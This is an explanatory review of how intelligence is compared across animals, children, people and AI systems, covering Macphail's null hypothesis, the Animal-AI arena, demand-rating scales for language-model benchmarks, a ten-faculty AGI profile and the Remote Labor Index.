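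The hypothesis rules out both qualitative and quantitative differences. Species differ qualitatively if one has a mental mechanism that another lacks, and quantitatively if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently, for instance by learning faster or making fewer errors once it has learned. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, also defended comparisons between distantly related species against critics who thought each species' ways of learning were too specialised to compare.

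Matching experiments show how an apparent difference between species can disappear. An animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and has to choose the circle from two further pictures. It might learn the general rule of choosing the picture that matches, or it might memorise what to do for each arrangement of pictures. Researchers can find out which by testing it with new pictures. Monkeys usually coped with these, but early studies suggested that pigeons had only memorised the arrangements. Even some of the pigeons' successes were doubtful, because birds trained with red and green did well with yellow and blue, which pigeons treat as similar to red and green respectively.

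Colombo and Scarf trace the pigeons' failures to two details of their training, the number of times a bird had to peck the sample before it could choose and the number of different pictures.

| Animal | Responses to the sample | Pictures used in training | Could it match new pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0 or 1 | 3 | No |
| Pigeon | 10 or 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Pigeon | 20 | 2 | No |
| Monkey | 1 | 2 | Yes |

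If a pigeon doesn't have to peck the sample picture, the sample and both choices appear together, and the bird can memorise the whole display. If the choices appear only after 20 pecks, it is more likely to treat the sample as something to match. The number of pictures used in training also matters, because two pictures allow only four displays, which are easy to memorise, while three allow twelve. With the right training, pigeons matched new pictures as well as monkeys did, and they failed in the same case, when both new pictures were shapes.

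The early failures were therefore false negatives. The pigeons could learn the rule, but they tended to memorise displays, and the usual training did nothing to discourage this. Still, the monkeys learned the rule without the extra help. Colombo and Scarf accept that species differ quantitatively, and think the main difference is how carefully researchers have to adjust the conditions before an animal shows what it can do. If we care about how much training an agent needs, as Chollet does, that could be a difference in intelligence.

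### Replies to Macphail

Most of the commentaries published with the 1987 article were negative. Two neuroscientists called the hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Later opinion was more favourable. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduced a collection of papers about the hypothesis that covered animals from eels to parrots. Nearly all the contributors agreed that species do not differ qualitatively in intelligence, but most rejected the claim that they do not differ quantitatively.

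Some critics think the evidence already refutes Macphail. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that intelligence varies between species, and that some animals do more than learn associations. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a difference in how primates and pigeons learn to sort pictures. Primates learn faster when the sorting rule depends on a single feature, so that ignoring the others helps, but pigeons do not.

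A defender of Macphail can always reply that some contextual variable explains the result. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* is sympathetic to the hypothesis but concedes that it may be impossible to disprove, because researchers can never be sure that the conditions suit every species. This is a serious weakness. It would be more reasonable to ask the defender to name the variable and predict what will happen when researchers change it, as they did with the pigeons' pecks. If the difference survives several such changes, a real difference in capability becomes the better explanation.

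Failing to find a difference also isn't evidence that there is none, especially in a study of a few animals. Several contributors to the 2021 collection therefore recommended Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence of no difference from results too weak to support either conclusion.

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed evidence on whether animals have anything like *g*, the general factor in human test scores. They found that recent studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but cautioned that researchers still had to show that a statistical factor in animals' scores reflects it.

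This caution seems right. If some mice are hungrier than others and every test offers food as a reward, the hungrier mice may do better on all the tests. That would produce a general factor even if all the mice reasoned equally well. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make the general point in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and they also question ranking species by cognitive ability. In any case, a general factor among mice would only show that mice differ from one another, so it wouldn't test Macphail's hypothesis, which is about whether mice differ from pigeons.

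### One test for people and a simple program

Researchers can try to design a single test that assumes very little about who is taking it, instead of adjusting a test to each species. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) took this approach in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, using a simplified practical test that follows the general idea of Legg and Hutter's definition. They gave it to 20 people aged 20 to 50 from a university department and to Q-learning, the basic learning method that Legg and Veness also tested.

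Each of the seven exercises takes place in a small network of cells. Two characters called Good and Evil move around it in fixed, repeating patterns. The test-taker earns a reward for landing on Good's cell and a penalty for landing on Evil's, but has to find out which character is which. The smallest exercise has three cells and 20 moves, and the largest has nine cells and 80 moves. The average reward can range from −1 to 1, and moving at random earns 0 on average.

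The test is designed to avoid favouring any type of subject. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, explain that they avoided arranging the cells in a grid because people and many animals have a built-in sense of direction that would help them. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have identified Evil.

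The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that people's true average could have been anywhere from about 0.09 below the program's to about 0.05 above it. Even at the top of that range, people would have only a small lead over a program that its testers did not consider very intelligent.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test had failed, and offered several explanations:

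- The environments were so small that Q-learning could keep track of most of the situations it met.
- Good and Evil never reacted to anything, so nobody gained by understanding other agents.
- Each exercise was independent of the others, so people could not build on what they had learned.
- The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept the best, while the people came to the test without any such preparation.

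Rejecting every test on which a simple program does as well as people would be circular, since no test could then show that the two are equal. But the explanations are convincing because they depend on the test's design, not its result. They also suggest experiments, such as adding characters that react.

The test did work to some extent within each group, since scores fell as the patterns became more complex, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. A test can therefore measure something real in people and in programs without putting them on a common scale.

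### Children and AI agents in a virtual arena

Richer environments are more likely to reveal abilities that people have and simple programs lack. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) used a three-dimensional virtual arena in which the goal is to collect coloured "fruit". They adapted many of its tasks from laboratory experiments with animals. A later paper, *The Animal-AI Environment*, notes that other virtual worlds also have realistic physics but none directly targets research on animal cognition.

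Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 AI agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 tasks, four from each of ten levels. The agents were entries to a 2019 competition, so the results are dated. Developers could train the agents with the objects in the arena but did not see the test tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.605 and the agents 0.341. The two best agents scored 0.49, higher than only about 22% of the children.

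The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent did better than a randomly chosen child at each level, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Level | Typical task | Chance that the agent did better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach food in an open space | 35% |
| 2 | Choose the better of two rewards | 43% |
| 3 | Get around or over an obstacle | 3% |
| 4 | Avoid dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Work out where food must be | 13% |
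| 6 | Repeat earlier kinds of task with new colours and shapes | 10% |
| 7 | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8 | Remember food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
| 9 | Compare numbers of rewards | 14% |
| 10 | Move objects to get at food | 25% |

The children and the agents did not differ significantly on the first two levels. The children did clearly better on the rest, and the agents' mistakes help explain why. Both leading agents kept pushing against a transparent wall with food behind it instead of going around. Agents also did much worse on a simple task after the walls and floor changed colour, even though the colours did not affect the solution. Many agents had probably learned cues that happened to work in training, and testing under new conditions is a good way to reveal this.

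Trrrrr's developers rewarded the agent for moving upwards so that it would look for ramps. In one task it circled on a ramp instead of searching for the hidden food. The leading agents were also inconsistent when they had to wait for a larger reward. The agent ironbar succeeded in ordinary light but failed when the lights went out at intervals, while Trrrrr did the reverse. Neither result is good evidence of a general ability to wait.

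### What the arena failed to hold constant

The children had twice as long as the agents for each task, because their reactions were slower and they viewed the arena on a computer screen. The agents received their own speed directly as data, but the children had to read it from a display, which may explain why the two leading agents beat the average child on several tasks with the lights out. Points fell over time, so a child who moved carefully towards the food could get the same low score as an agent that wandered at random.

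The children took part at home without a researcher present, so their parents may have helped. Older children did not do reliably better than younger ones. However, the children fell into two loose groups associated with how often they played games with a joystick, so the test partly measured practice at video games.

The hardest level shows how much the interface mattered. Human infants can pull a string to get an object at about 42 weeks, and gorillas at about 26 weeks. Yet children aged 6 to 10 did badly on a virtual version of such a task. There was no action for pulling, so they had to turn away and push a handle, or back into it. The hook was also too large to see all at once. If we had tested only the virtual task, we might have wrongly concluded that these children lacked an ability that most children develop in infancy.

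The main result still holds, since the children easily outperformed the agents even after Voudouris and colleagues excluded test-takers who did badly on the first level, which removed 24 of 54 agents but only 7 of 59 children. The comparison is strong evidence that these agents could not do some things that the children could, but much weaker evidence about which mental ability the agents lacked. The researchers could not find out how developers had trained the agents, because the competition did not require them to disclose it.

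### Rating what a task demands

Voudouris and colleagues called the ten levels somewhat arbitrary and centred on humans, and asked for a more objective measure of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed one for written questions in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, with a description and examples for each level. Eleven of these scales cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge.

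For example, in a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble might be a level 4 demand on understanding other minds, but it requires no reasoning about quantities.

The last two scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more thought. One measures how unusual the question is, since a system may have memorised common ones. The other measures how much work the question involves. An agent that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though no sum is harder than the rest. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard it is to guess the answer.

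A model's ability to meet a given demand is estimated as the level of that demand at which a curve fitted to the model's success rate crosses 50%. The curve is based only on questions on which that demand is at least as high as every other. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had a level of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

Unlike an average score, this estimate doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. It also doesn't depend on who else takes the test, so adding a better model, a child or a parrot would leave Llama's level unchanged. That is a major advantage for a common scale, but so far it is mostly theoretical for comparisons between species, because Zhou and colleagues tested only language models and used only text questions.

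The ratings can also explain failures. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, although its average level is well above the average demand.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, and tested 15 language models. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in having more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at reasoning, learning and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

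They then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings whether a particular language model would answer a question correctly, and compared it with predictors that used the text of the questions. On familiar kinds of question, the ratings-based model distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternative. Its probabilities were also more reliable, meaning that when it predicted a 70% chance of success, the language model's actual success rate was closer to 70%. On new tasks and benchmarks, it predicted success substantially better than the alternatives.

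An average score on one benchmark is usually a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar tasks, so the result is good evidence that the scales capture something that matters across many tasks. It is weaker evidence that each scale measures what its name suggests, because questions that are demanding on one scale are often demanding on others. Ratings for forming new concepts, for example, had correlations above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales. A model that fails questions rated high on concept formation and one of those scales may lack either ability.

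### A profile of ten faculties

A Google DeepMind team that includes Shane Legg has proposed a more direct comparison with people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, replace a single score with a profile of ten faculties. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Eight of the faculties are basic building blocks:

- Perception: taking in information from the senses or from text.
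- Generation: producing speech, text or actions.
- Attention: focusing on what matters.
- Learning: gaining new knowledge and skills.
- Memory: storing and retrieving information.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

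Evaluators would first test a system on many tasks that its developers have not seen. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they would calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The paper profiles three invented systems rather than real ones because Burnell and colleagues think current benchmarks are inadequate, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

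This returns to ranking against people, which Legg and Hutter rejected because they wanted an absolute scale. Ranking has some advantages here, since the reference group is human and doesn't change with every new machine. But it cannot show how far apart two systems are if both outperform everyone in the sample.

The proposed thresholds also need care. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, but most people fall below the median on at least one. If each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, close to the typical figure for human abilities, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A machine could miss this threshold and still have a more even profile than most people in the sample.

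Like Legg and Hutter, Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. They require a machine to keep track of information as well as people do, but not to have anything like human short-term memory. This makes it possible to compare very different systems, but Block's objection about lookup tables still applies.

Tools make the scores harder to interpret. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test then has the same problem for them.

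The framework leaves propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks, to separate tests. A swindler and an honest agent who understand other people equally well should therefore get the same score for social cognition, but whether they do depends on the tasks. Burnell and colleagues include the ability to "respond appropriately in social situations", and an evaluator who marks a skilful lie as inappropriate would be grading honesty as well as understanding.

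### Testing agents on paid work

A more direct way to measure goal achievement is to give agents real jobs. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in a 2025 paper of that name, tests AI agents on freelance projects that people have done for pay. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

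This is strong evidence that AI agents have become far better at completing such work. The index has an obvious claim to relevance because clients wanted these projects done, whereas finding Good in a network of cells has no practical use. It also avoids some of the difficulties of comparing minds, because a client who needs a finished design doesn't have to know whether the designer has eyes, gets bored or has read a great many design manuals.

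The index provides little evidence about cognition because an agent may succeed through better planning, more knowledge, better software or checking its work more often. Fable's score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that it is better than 41.3% of professionals. The professional in each comparison does that kind of work for a living, so one person who attempted every project might also get a low score.

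Large changes in such a score can come from smaller changes in reliability. Suppose every project has ten steps, an agent has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the project. An agent that gets 69% of steps right would complete about 2.5% of projects. At 86% it would complete about 22%, and at 92% about 43%. Real projects are not this uniform, but the example shows that a score twice as high need not mean twice the capability.

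A system can also succeed at learning something new but fail at paid work. GPT-6 Astra got almost everything right on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning, but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. The games are short and give constant feedback, whereas a client's project may require specialised knowledge and many steps without a mistake.

Burnell and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index as an example of a test that can guide decisions about using AI and help predict its economic effects. They see cognitive tests as a complement that can help explain why a system fails. An evaluator could combine the two by rating each freelance project for the abilities it demands. If an agent failed mainly on projects that required spatial reasoning, that would suggest a weakness in that ability, while failures spread evenly over long projects would suggest that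 it makes too many small mistakes.
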